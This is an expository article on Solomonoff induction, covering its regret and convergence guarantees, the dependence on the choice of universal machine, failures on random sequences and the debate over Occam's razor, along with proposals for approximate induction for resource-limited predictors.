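# Solomonoff induction and the search for a similar foundation for imperfect, resource-limited predictors

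## Predicting a sequence by weighing all programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages what the programs print next. Ray Solomonoff developed the method in the early 1960s. A later proof shows that its total error stays finite whenever a computable process generates the data. No computer can carry out the method, so its proponents mostly treat it as a standard for judging methods that computers can run.

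Practical prediction methods look nothing like Solomonoff induction. They run for a limited time, throw away data, and rely on models that their users know to be false, yet they often work. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Manfred (2015) asked for a theory that would explain why, an analogue of Solomonoff induction that "works for known reasons but doesn't require perfection".

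### The task

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers symbols that arrive one at a time, each a 0 or a 1 for simplicity. A predictor in this setup is a rule that turns the symbols seen so far into a probability for each possible next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can rewrite almost any inductive question as a question about the next item in a sequence, such as the colour of the next raven or tomorrow's stock market.

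Something generates the symbols. Call its probability distribution the source, and write $\mu(x)$ for the probability that the sequence begins with the string $x$. The source is a measure, which means that the empty string has probability 1 and that no probability disappears as strings grow:

$$\mu(x) = \mu(x0) + \mu(x1).$$

The probability that the symbol $b$ follows $x$ is then $\mu(xb)/\mu(x)$, so any measure doubles as a predictor.

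The difficulty is that nobody hands the predictor $\mu$. A Bayesian draws up a list of candidate measures $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, gives each a positive starting weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted average, or mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

Bayes' rule updates the weights as data come in. After the string $x$, candidate $i$ has weight $w_i\,\mu_i(x)/\xi(x)$, which is its starting weight times the probability it assigned to $x$, divided by $\xi(x)$ so that the weights add up to 1.

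### A mixture small enough to work by hand

Suppose there are three candidates: a fair coin with weight 1/2, the rule "always 1" with weight 1/4, and the alternating sequence 1010... with weight 1/4. Suppose also that the first three symbols are all 1s.

| Seen so far | Weight of fair coin | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of 1010... | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
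| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the string 1, 1, 1 has probability 1/8 under the coin, and multiplying by the coin's starting weight of 1/2 gives 1/16. The string has probability 1 under "always 1", and multiplying by that program's starting weight of 1/4 gives 4/16. It has probability 0 under the alternating sequence, which therefore has no weight left. Dividing the two remaining weights by their sum gives 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for "always 1", so the probability of another 1 is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

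To score such predictions, most of this literature uses log loss. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to the symbol that then appeared, it pays

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}.$$

The loss is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and infinite when something happens that was given probability 0. The mixture's three losses were 0.42, 1 and 0.26 bits, for a total of 1.68 bits. This total equals $-\log_2 \xi(111)$, because the step-by-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole string. "Always 1" would have had no loss, so the mixture's regret against it, the surplus over a rival's loss on the same data, is 1.68 bits. The regret can never exceed 2 bits, however long the run of 1s, because "always 1" contributes 1/4 to the probability the mixture gives every such run. A mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of its members gives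 it, a property called dominance.

Regret compares two predictors on data that have already come in. To compare them in advance one averages over what the source might do, and the expected extra log loss from predicting with $\xi$ when $\mu$ generates the data is the KL divergence:

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\xi) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

Suppose the coin is fair and the three 1s came up by luck. On the fourth toss, the mixture's prediction of 0.9 has an expected loss 0.74 bits higher than the correct probability of one half.

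The rule for weights can permanently discard a candidate after one error. Suppose the candidates are "always 1" and a fair coin, and the source prints a million 1s and then a 0. The weight of "always 1" drops to zero. Only the fair coin is left, so the mixture gives each later symbol a probability of one half, even though "always 1" was right a million times out of a million and one. A longer list of candidates would contain something better, such as "mostly 1", and Solomonoff's list includes every program.

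### Random bits and a universal machine

Picture a computer with an input tape that it reads in one direction only and an output tape that it can extend but never erase. Such a device is a monotone machine, and if it can imitate every other machine of its kind, given suitable instructions at the start of the input, it is universal. Now toss a fair coin to fill the input tape and watch what comes out. A particular program of $L$ bits turns up at the start of the tape with probability $2^{-L}$. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, define the universal mixture in these terms, as the probability that the output begins with $x$:

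$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that make the machine print output beginning with $x$, but would not do so without their last bit. The probability of a continuation $y$ is $M(xy)/M(x)$. Conditioning on the data means discarding every program whose output has disagreed with it.

A sum over deterministic programs is also a mixture over probability distributions, because the later bits of a program can serve as random data for the earlier ones. Suppose that $c$ bits suffice to instruct the machine to copy the rest of its input to the output. Every $n$-bit string then has a program $c + n$ bits long, which contributes $2^{-c} \times 2^{-n}$ to the sum. This is the probability that a fair coin would produce the string, multiplied by a starting weight of $2^{-c}$. Similarly, if $r$ bits tell the universal machine to imitate another machine $T$, then $M(x)$ is at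 least $2^{-r}$ times the probability that $T$ prints $x$ when its own input is random. $M$ therefore dominates every distribution that a machine can produce in this way.

The weights connect the method with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a universal machine $U$:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A short program can print a million 1s, but the results of a million coin tosses almost never have a program much shorter than the results themselves. $M$ counts long programs as well as short ones, but Gács and Vitányi give a theorem by which $-\log_2 M(x)$ differs from the length of the shortest program whose output starts with $x$ by at most about twice the logarithm of that length. In that sense the mixture prefers simple explanations, though the significance of this is disputed. Solomonoff was the first to prove that changing the universal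 machine changes complexities by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Sterkenburg points out, however, that for one given sequence a suitable choice of machine can make the difference as large as one likes.

The universal mixture $M$ also gives a higher probability than the three-candidate mixture to a long run ending. In the small example, the probability that a run of $n$ 1s will break at the next step is $1/(2^n+2)$, which is below one in a thousand after ten 1s. Under $M$ it shrinks only about as fast as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, because every $n$ has a program "print $n$ ones, then a zero", whose length grows only like $\log_2 n$. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, proves the corresponding result for runs of zeros. He warns that ten thousand years of sunrises would make the chance of a dark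 morning one in 3,650,000 only if the run of sunrises were all that anyone knew about the Sun.

### Programs that stop printing

A program can print three symbols and then compute forever without printing a fourth. In the worked example, we can replace the alternating sequence with a program that prints 1, 1, 1 and then nothing, keeping the starting weight of 1/4. After three 1s, the coin has weight 1/9 and the other two have 4/9 each. The mixture now gives probability 1/2 to another 1 and 1/18 to a 0. These add up to 5/9, and the missing 4/9 is the weight of the program that has no next symbol. If a fourth symbol does arrive, that program's weight drops to zero and it no longer contributes to the missing probability.

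$M$ contains infinitely many such programs, so it satisfies only

$$M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1),$$

which makes it a semimeasure. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) accordingly speaks of "continuation weights" and keeps the word probability for cases where the numbers add up.

We can't simply throw out the silent programs, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will print again. But we can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more and more programs for more and more steps, adding $2^{-L}$ each time a program of length $L$ prints $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but there is no general way to compute how far it still has to go. Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicomputable. Levin proves that the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures has a member that dominates all the others, and notes that the class of computable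 measures has no such member. Having a universal element therefore requires letting programs fall silent. Sterkenburg accordingly regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity, and is unconvinced by attempts to interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends.

Solomonoff never liked the gap, so he kept rescaling the numbers to add up to 1. According to Gács and Vitányi, he argued the point at length with Levin and with the logician Robert Solovay. The rescaled values can no longer be approximated from below. Around 1992 Solovay also proved that every way of turning $M$ into a measure distorts the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. In 2008 Solomonoff replied that if a computable source generates the data, the expected distortion under his own rescaling goes quickly to zero as the sequence grows. For prediction, at least,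 it therefore seems fine to use whichever version is more convenient.

### Who proved what

Solomonoff published the idea before it had a clean definition. In a 1960 report he proposed giving a string the probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest description has $n$ bits. This fails as a general scheme because there are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, so each length contributes a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. He patched it with an extra factor that shrinks with length. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models of induction, one of which bases prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the sequence. He acknowledged in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." Another of the four models was a plain mixture over all computable measures, and Solomonoff already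 saw that this mixture was not itself computable.

Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971. His framework includes the one-way machines, the random input and the proof that a universal semimeasure exists. He built it to study randomness and complexity, and prediction was a side benefit. Zvonkin and Levin introduced the universal semimeasure in their 1970 survey. In the same survey, they wrote that it matches the intuitive idea of "a priori probability" but that its incomputability causes difficulties for anyone who wants to base mathematical statistics on it.

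### Fifty years of stock prices

Solomonoff induction can be approximated by trying many programs instead of all of them, stopping each at a time limit, keeping those that reproduce the data, and averaging their predictions. This approaches the full method as computing power grows. Manfred imagined running it on the largest supercomputer available, with the last 50 years of stock prices as data, in the hope of getting rich. According to the post, the machine would run out of time before finding a single useful program that reproduces the prices exactly.

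A blind search over programs fails badly on stock prices. Suppose a short program captured everything predictable about one share over fifty years, or about 12,500 trading days, and left one unpredictable bit per day. A program that prints the actual record would still need those 12,500 bits at its end, and a blind search would have $2^{12{,}500}$ possible endings to try. In the 1990s Solomonoff founded a company to predict stocks with his theories, but he gave it up because, in words reported by Gács and Vitányi, "convergence was not fast enough."

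One can object that the search is needlessly stupid. In the discussion under Manfred's other post, *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, several readers correctly point out that a hypothesis can be a probability distribution, which does not have to contain the random bits. This removes the problem of the $2^{12{,}500}$ tails, but it leaves the harder case, in which every distribution that the machine has time to run is wrong about the market. Manfred does not think this case can be solved by logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that one lacks the time to work out. A predictor would average over guesses about what the full Solomonoff mixture would predict. But the methods of 2015 narrowed such guesses by finding proofs, and searching through proofs about programs takes at least as much computation as running the programs.

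Professional price forecasters, by contrast, fit curves, smooth the data, treat whatever they cannot explain as noise, and accept models that got part of the past wrong. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* emphasizes how strange this is. The word "overfitting" implies that a simple model known to be false can deserve more trust than a complicated one that has fit all the data so far.

Together, the two posts call for a foundation as general as Solomonoff induction, rather than a separate justification for each technique. It should give some weight to models that are wrong about some of the data. Manfred sketches one scheme for this, which penalizes a model by the number of bits needed to correct it. The foundation should also apply to predictors with the limited time they actually have. Manfred asks for methods that demonstrably lead to useful predictions "not merely in the limit of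 lots of computing time".

Such a foundation should also explain why these predictors succeed. A reader with the username jacob_cannell replied that what Manfred wanted already existed in neural networks that learn to predict their own future input. Manfred didn't dispute that such systems work, but asked for proofs of optimality and generality. In a note added to the post, Manfred had also conceded that two existing lines of work already covered much of the ground. Minimum message length chooses the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data. "Probably approximately correct" learning can provide a guarantee even if none of the hypotheses considered is true.

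The last requirement is a way to find a few candidate models, since a limited predictor cannot list them all. The predictor must also divide its time between looking for better models and using the best one it has. The amount of information a model discards is a poor guide to the size of its error, although Manfred first thought of grading models this way. With hurricanes, for example, a small difference in the starting conditions can send the storm along a quite different route.

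One theory may not be able to meet all of these demands. Another commenter, V_V, thought that the goals of generality and provability conflict. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs), then some learning tasks are intractable for every method, so a guarantee that covers all tasks has to be weak enough to hold for those too. V_V expected any such bound to be at least exponential.

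## What Solomonoff induction guarantees, and why

Solomonoff induction has two guarantees. The first limits how far the mixture's log loss can exceed a rival's on any sequence. The second limits the distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, provided the true source is among the hypotheses. Both follow from dominance, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, call the essential property of Solomonoff's prior.

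### Nearly as good as every rival

Let $\nu$ be any hypothesis in the mixture and $w$ its starting weight. The mixture's probability for a string $x$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is $w\,\nu(x)$. This gives dominance:

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\nu(x).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the inequality around:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

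The left side is the mixture's total log loss on $x$, and $-\log_2\nu(x)$ is the rival's. The regret is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Neither line depends on where $x$ came from, so the bound holds even for data an adversary picked to make the mixture perform badly.

If $w = 2^{-100}$, the mixture's regret against this rival is at most 100 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a trillion. Over the 12,500 trading days of the stock example, that averages at most 0.008 bits a day. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* how such losses correspond to file sizes, since an outcome with probability $p$ takes roughly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode. A file compressed with the mixture's predictions is thus at most about 100 bits longer than one compressed with the rival's, and naming the rival at the top of the file would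 take about 100 bits too.

In the universal mixture, the weight of $\nu$ is at least $2^{-K(\nu)}$ up to a constant factor, so the allowance is roughly the length in bits of the rival's shortest program. This makes the guarantee seriously weak when that program is long. If it takes up a megabyte, the allowance is eight million bits. A predictor that always gives both symbols probability one half loses exactly one bit per symbol, or only 12,500 bits over 12,500 days at one symbol per day, so the guarantee is worthless over that period.

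### From small regret to true probabilities

Now suppose that the source $\mu$ is itself one of the hypotheses, with weight $w$. The regret bound against $\mu$ is

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

for every string $x$ of $n$ symbols that $\mu$ can produce. Average both sides over those strings, each weighted by its probability under $\mu$. The right side stays the same. The left side becomes the KL divergence over the first $n$ symbols, $D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi)$, which is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ as well.

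The next step splits this total into single predictions. A string's probability is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before step $t$, and $\mathbf{E}$ for the average over what $\mu$ might produce, we get the chain rule

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}[d_t], \qquad d_t = \sum_{b} \mu(b\,|\,x_{<t})\,\log_2\frac{\mu(b\,|\,x_{<t})}{\xi(b\,|\,x_{<t})}.$$

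No $d_t$ is negative, because no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. The $d_t$ therefore can't cancel each other out, and their sum is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however many steps there are.

It remains to get from divergence to squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the mixture's is $q$, then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\ge\; 2(p-q)^2.$$

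To see this, hold $p$ fixed and move $q$ away from it. Both sides start at 0. The left side changes at the rate $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$ and the right side at the rate $4(q-p)$. Since $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast. The left side is $\ln 2 \cdot d_t$. The right side is the squared error added over both symbols, because a probability that is too high for a 1 is too low by the same amount for a 0. Adding up all the steps gives

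$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_b \big(\xi(b\,|\,x_{<t}) - \mu(b\,|\,x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \ln 2\cdot\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

The argument still holds if some programs stop producing output, because one can treat "no further output" as a third symbol, to which $\mu$ assigns probability zero. Solomonoff published the convergence theorem for the universal mixture in 1978. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, points out that the same proof covers a Bayesian mixture over any countable list of hypotheses.

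With $w = 2^{-100}$, the expected sum of squared errors is at most 69.3. A step on which the probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to this sum, counting both symbols, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 347,000. Because the expected sum of squared errors is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1.

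The expected number of large errors does not rule out a sizeable chance of many more. In the example, it allows up to a 39% chance of 8,930 or more steps with an error of at least 0.1. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a sharper result for the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of error that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that its total reaches $\ln(1/w) + c$ is at most $e^{-c/2}$. This lowers the 39% limit in the example to less than 1 in 20,000.

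If the source is deterministic, no averaging is needed because only one sequence can occur. The source's own loss on that sequence is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, so this happens fewer than 100 times in total.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two properties one might want in a universal predictor, reliability and optimality. A predictor is reliable if its predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities whenever a computable source generates the data. It is optimal if it predicts nearly as well as every rival in some pool on any data, whatever their source. The universal mixture is reliable by the convergence theorem and optimal by the regret bound.

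Rathmanner and Hutter consider the assumption that the world is computable very weak, since every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate, and cites a quip by the statistician Schervish that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' computability restrictions. The optimality guarantee doesn't need this assumption. It compares the universal mixture only with computable predictors, and any prediction method that people could actually run is computable, whether or not the world is. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction: we can't show that induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does. However, the universal mixture is not itself a computable predictor, a difficulty that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

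The mixture's optimality gives a guarantee even when the convergence bound does not apply. Suppose a biased coin's probability of a 1 is a number that no program can compute, so the source is not on the list. Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts a 1 with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ ones in $n$ tosses, is still a very short program. Its regret against the true bias is at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 13.6 bits over 12,500 tosses, and the mixture's loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter generalize this by showing that if any computable predictor does well on an incomputable source, in the sense of small KL divergence, so does the universal mixture.

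The mixture can be optimal without its predictions approaching those of a good rival. Regret is a running total, so a loss of half a bit to the rival on one step can be offset by a gain on the next, and this can continue forever. Squared errors can't cancel in this way. The convergence proof avoids the problem by averaging over the source. Nothing beats the true probabilities on average, so there are no expected gains to offset the losses. That step requires a true source on the list. Sterkenburg therefore rejects a definition of optimality that requires the mixture to converge on every sequence where some member of its pool does. That requirement is too strong, because even two universal mixtures, each with bounded regret against the other, can disagree forever on some sequences.

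### What the bounds leave open

The convergence theorem limits the total error but not how late errors can occur. Consider a source that prints 1s for the first $10^{100}$ symbols and then tosses a fair coin. A short program describes this source, so the bound on total error is small, yet the mixture predicts 1 almost with certainty when the switch comes. Nobody can determine how much more error the bound allows, because it depends on the weight of the true source, which is unknown.

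Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on future errors. After the first $n$ symbols, $x$, the bound is about $\ln 2\,(K(\mu\,|\,x) + K(n))$, where $K(\mu\,|\,x)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source when the program can read the data so far. In their example, a source prints the same complicated image repeatedly. If the image takes a million bits to describe, the bound before any data is seen is also about a million bits. After one complete copy, the program needs only an instruction to repeat the image, so the bound on future errors becomes very small. The bound is informative when the future resembles the past, but we can't establish from the data that it will.

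Even on an endless run of 1s, the errors do not shrink smoothly. After $n$ ones, the mixture gives a 0 a probability within a constant factor of $2^{-K(n)}$. Round numbers have short programs, so a 0 gets a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that observers rarely know exactly how many cases they have seen, and that averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks. This seems reasonable for a person observing ravens, but less so for a computer that keeps an exact count.

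The squared error can also be small when the relative error about rare events is large. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that prints a 1 at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}n^{-3}$, and otherwise a 0. With probability 0.45, it prints only 0s. In that case, the mixture's probability for a 1 goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but no faster than about $1/n^2$, so the ratio between the mixture's probability and the true one grows without limit.

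### The choice of machine

All of these constants depend on the choice of universal machine. For example, given a universal machine $U$, we can build another, $U'$, that prints only 0s unless its input starts with a particular million-bit password, after which it behaves like $U$. $U'$ is still universal, but any hypothesis it can express only with the password has a weight smaller by a factor of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ than under $U$, and a regret bound a million bits worse. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

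Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the choice matters only for short sequences, and that one can lengthen a sequence by putting background knowledge, even all of science, in front of it. They are right about the long run if a computable source generates the data, because any two universal mixtures then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and hence to each other. But "short" means short compared with the constant, and with a million-bit password, a good deal of scientific knowledge is still short.

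Sterkenburg sees no principled way to single out a natural machine. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective one, but by 2009 he had come to accept the choice as a subjective part of the method and a way to include prior information.

### Random sequences on which the mixture fails

The convergence theorem holds with probability 1, so the mixture can fail to converge on some sequences. Some of these failures are harmless: if a fair coin produced only 0s, the mixture would rightly stop predicting one half. The more interesting question is whether the mixture converges on every sequence that really looks like the output of its source.

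The standard way to make "looks like" precise is Martin-Löf randomness. In Levin's version of the definition, an infinite sequence is random with respect to $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

$$M(x) \le c\,\mu(x)$$

for every initial part $x$ of the sequence, where $M$ is the universal mixture. In other words, the universal mixture never beats $\mu$ by more than a fixed number of bits. The sequence of 0s fails this test for a fair coin, since $\mu(x)$ halves at every step while $M(x)$ stays above a positive constant.

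No universal mixture converges on every sequence that is random in this sense. Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity contained a proof that the mixture does converge on all of them, but the proof had a gap, and Hutter (2003) asked whether the theorem was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*. Hutter and Muchnik then constructed a universal semimeasure that fails to converge on one random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved the general result, for every universal mixture, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*.

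Their simpler proof uses the probability that is missing because some programs stop producing output. They build a sequence one symbol at a time. At step $n$, they add a 0 if $M$ gives the resulting string a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, the fair coin's probability for it, and a 1 otherwise. When they add a 1, the string ending in 0 has more than half of the available $2^{-(n-1)}$, so less than $2^{-n}$ is left for the string ending in 1. $M$ never gives the sequence so far more than the coin's probability, so the sequence is random by definition.

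One of the hypotheses in $M$ is a copy of $M$ that gives probability zero to every string containing a 1 that this rule does not allow. The copy is lower semicomputable, and so included in $M$, because approximating $M$ from below is enough to confirm that a 1 is allowed. It agrees with $M$ along the constructed sequence, so it always keeps its starting weight. But each time the rule writes a 0, the copy gives a 1 no probability and does not raise the probability of the 0 to compensate. A fixed share of probability is therefore missing from $M$ infinitely often, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 cannot both approach one half. Lattimore and Hutter show, with a much longer proof, that even the probability of the symbol that actually comes next does not converge to one half.

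This matters little for prediction, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing any of these sequences. Lattimore and Hutter also cite a result by Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on the 2-random sequences, which meet a stricter standard of randomness and still include almost all the sequences a coin can produce. The regret bound still holds on the constructed sequence. The mixture's total loss stays within a constant of the coin's $n$ bits even though its probabilities keep straying from the coin's, so its gains and losses relative to the coin do cancel forever.

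The failure also occurs beyond fair coins and universal mixtures. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends the negative results to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition, and sees them as further weakening the method's standing as a gold standard. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that mixtures over coins of various biases can fail in a similar way when the list of biases has gaps. Hutter and Muchnik found a lower semicomputable mixture that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it is not universal, and nobody has established how fast it converges.

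### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Few people would object to it as a matter of convenience, but the claim that a preference for simplicity makes us more likely to find the truth is controversial. Some writers have thought that Solomonoff's theorem proves this claim. They argue that the universal mixture favours data with short programs and converges to the truth whenever the source is computable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth in essentially every case. Li and Vitányi suggest something close to this in their textbook when they announce a proof that "compression is almost always the best strategy".

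Sterkenburg (2016) argues that the convergence guarantee does not depend on favoring simplicity. The proof above requires only that the weight $w$ be positive. If we swap the weights of a source whose shortest program has 10 bits and one whose shortest program has 1,000, the new mixture still converges to the truth for every computable source. The same is true if we swap the weights in a million such pairs.

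The mixture with swapped weights is still a universal mixture, but for some other machine. This follows from a proof by Wood and colleagues that feeding random bits to universal machines yields exactly the Bayesian mixtures, with lower semicomputable weights, over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Sterkenburg adds in 2026 that random bits from a biased coin yield the same class of predictors, although a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length.

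The predictors that prefer short programs are thus the same ones that assume a lower semicomputable source. The argument for Occam's razor is therefore circular, because it shows only that these predictors are reliable when their assumption is true. Every Bayesian mixture is likewise reliable when the source is on its own list.

Five years before that paper, Rathmanner and Hutter made several points that can serve as a reply. One is that a mixture with simplicity weights learns simple sources quickly, because its error budget is about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. In the swapped mixture, the budget of the 10-bit source rises from about 7 to about 693. Rathmanner and Hutter also claim that any other reasonable choice of weights gives roughly the same bounds or worse ones. This is because a computable set of weights can also serve as a code. A program that contains the rule for the weights can specify a hypothesis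 of weight $v$ in about $\log_2(1/v)$ bits, so $K$ cannot exceed that number by more than the length of the rule.

The circularity objection does not remove this advantage, but the advantage holds only up to a constant that depends on the machine. The swapped mixture has its own machine, on which the supposedly complicated source has the short program. Speed is therefore a reason to favour hypotheses that are short in a given language only if one already expects the truth to be short in that language.

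Rathmanner and Hutter also try to derive the preference for simplicity from an assumption that does not mention it. If all 20-bit programs are equally probable, a program that needs only 10 bits gets 32 times the probability of one that needs 15, because the remaining bits can be filled in 1,024 ways rather than 32. They call this a "fundamental justification for Occam's razor". The arithmetic is right, but treating equally long programs equally is itself a choice. Sterkenburg objects that the same predictors also arise from unequal treatment, with a biased coin and a suitable machine, which removes the link with indifference.

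Rathmanner and Hutter's remaining defence is that the world is full of structure, and that everyone who learns anything relies on it. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible data. Rathmanner and Hutter think this is the wrong average to care about, because it treats a raven of some random colour as just as likely as another black one. They are surely right that everyone relies on structure. But they also acknowledge that the proof that learning works needs a general bias towards structured environments as a premise. This is a premise about the world, which is what Sterkenburg says the theorem has relied on all along.

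In 2016, Sterkenburg suggested applying the restriction to predictors instead of to nature. If every method we could devise is lower semicomputable, the universal mixture predicts about as well as any of them, which would be reason enough to care about it even without Occam's razor. By 2026 he had become more doubtful. The mixture's probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable, but its predictions, which are ratios of those probabilities, are not.

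## What it means to require a perfect model

The complaint that Solomonoff induction requires perfection can refer to any of three requirements. The first is exact fit, which means that a program keeps its weight only if its output matches every symbol so far. The second is realizability, which means that the true source must be among the hypotheses. The third is exact computation of the mixture. A predictor can meet one of these and fail another. For example, the earlier mixture of a fair coin and two fixed sequences is easy to compute exactly, but almost no real source is among its hypotheses. Exact computation depends on time and computability, while exact fit and realizability concern the models themselves. Exact fit is much less of a problem than realizability.

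### Programs with a list of corrections

Suppose a program prints $N$ bits and gets a fraction $P$ of them wrong. Manfred points out that we can make it exact by adding a list of its errors. Divide the output into chunks of $L$ bits. In front of each chunk, write the number of errors it contains, which takes about $\log_2(PL)$ bits, and then the position of each error, which takes $\log_2 L$ bits. The whole list costs

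$$\frac{N}{L}\log_2(PL) + NP\log_2 L \text{ bits}.$$

If a program predicts a million bits with a 1% error rate, each 1,000-bit chunk has about ten errors. Recording the number of errors in each chunk takes about 3,300 bits and recording their positions takes about 99,700, for a total of 103,000. A program that stores the data directly would need a million bits, so the corrected program is shorter as long as the original, imperfect program has fewer than about 897,000 bits. Correcting the errors lengthens the program, which lowers its weight but doesn't reduce it to zero.

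The shortest possible list would take about 80,800 bits. Manfred's is longer mainly because it puts the errors in a particular order. Ten positions can appear in about 3.6 million orders, and specifying one of them wastes 21.8 bits per chunk, or 21,800 bits in total. Solomonoff's mixture recovers these bits because it adds up the weights of all the programs that print the data, and each ordering of the list gives a separate program.

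The formula fails for short chunks, although Manfred presents it as an upper limit. With chunks of 100 bits it gives 66,400 bits, which is less than the theoretical minimum. Each chunk then has one error on average, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the formula includes no bits for recording the number of errors in each chunk. But some chunks have no errors and others have two or three. Recording this number takes about 1.9 bits per chunk, which brings the total to about 85,000 bits.

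A hypothesis that gives probabilities doesn't need a list of errors. It can give a probability of 99% to whichever bit the imperfect program prints, so that each correct bit has a log loss of 0.0145 bits and each error a loss of 6.64 bits. For 990,000 correct bits and 10,000 errors, the total is 80,800 bits, the same as for the best possible list. This hypothesis is a computable distribution, so the universal mixture already includes it. Requiring an exact fit therefore penalizes errors without ruling out models that make them.

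The list gets longer quickly as the error rate rises. At 10% the shortest list takes 469,000 bits, and at 50% it takes the full million, so the program saves nothing. This matters for Manfred's hurricanes, because once a simulated storm has taken the wrong route, the rest of the output may be right no more often than chance. Forecasters deal with this by restarting the simulation from new observations. That makes it a different hypothesis, whose predictions for tomorrow depend on today's data.

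### When none of the hypotheses is true

Realizability is harder to do without. Suppose the only hypotheses are a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, and they start with equal weights. The real coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them, so the base-2 logarithm of the odds follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with each toss. The walk eventually passes every limit in both directions, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty about one coin and near-certainty about the other. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 93% chance that the odds favour one of the coins by more than 1,000 to 1.

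Either coin has an expected log loss of

$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23 \approx 1.085 \text{ bits}$$

per toss, against 1 bit for the correct probability of one half. The regret theorem still holds, so the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of whichever coin has done better. On average the mixture even does slightly better than either coin, with a loss of about 10,811 bits over 10,000 tosses instead of 10,850, because it predicts close to one half whenever the odds are near even. Someone who always predicted one half would lose only 10,000 bits.

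The mixture would have done that if it had never updated its weights. Its first prediction is correct, because the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, but learning from the data makes its later predictions worse.

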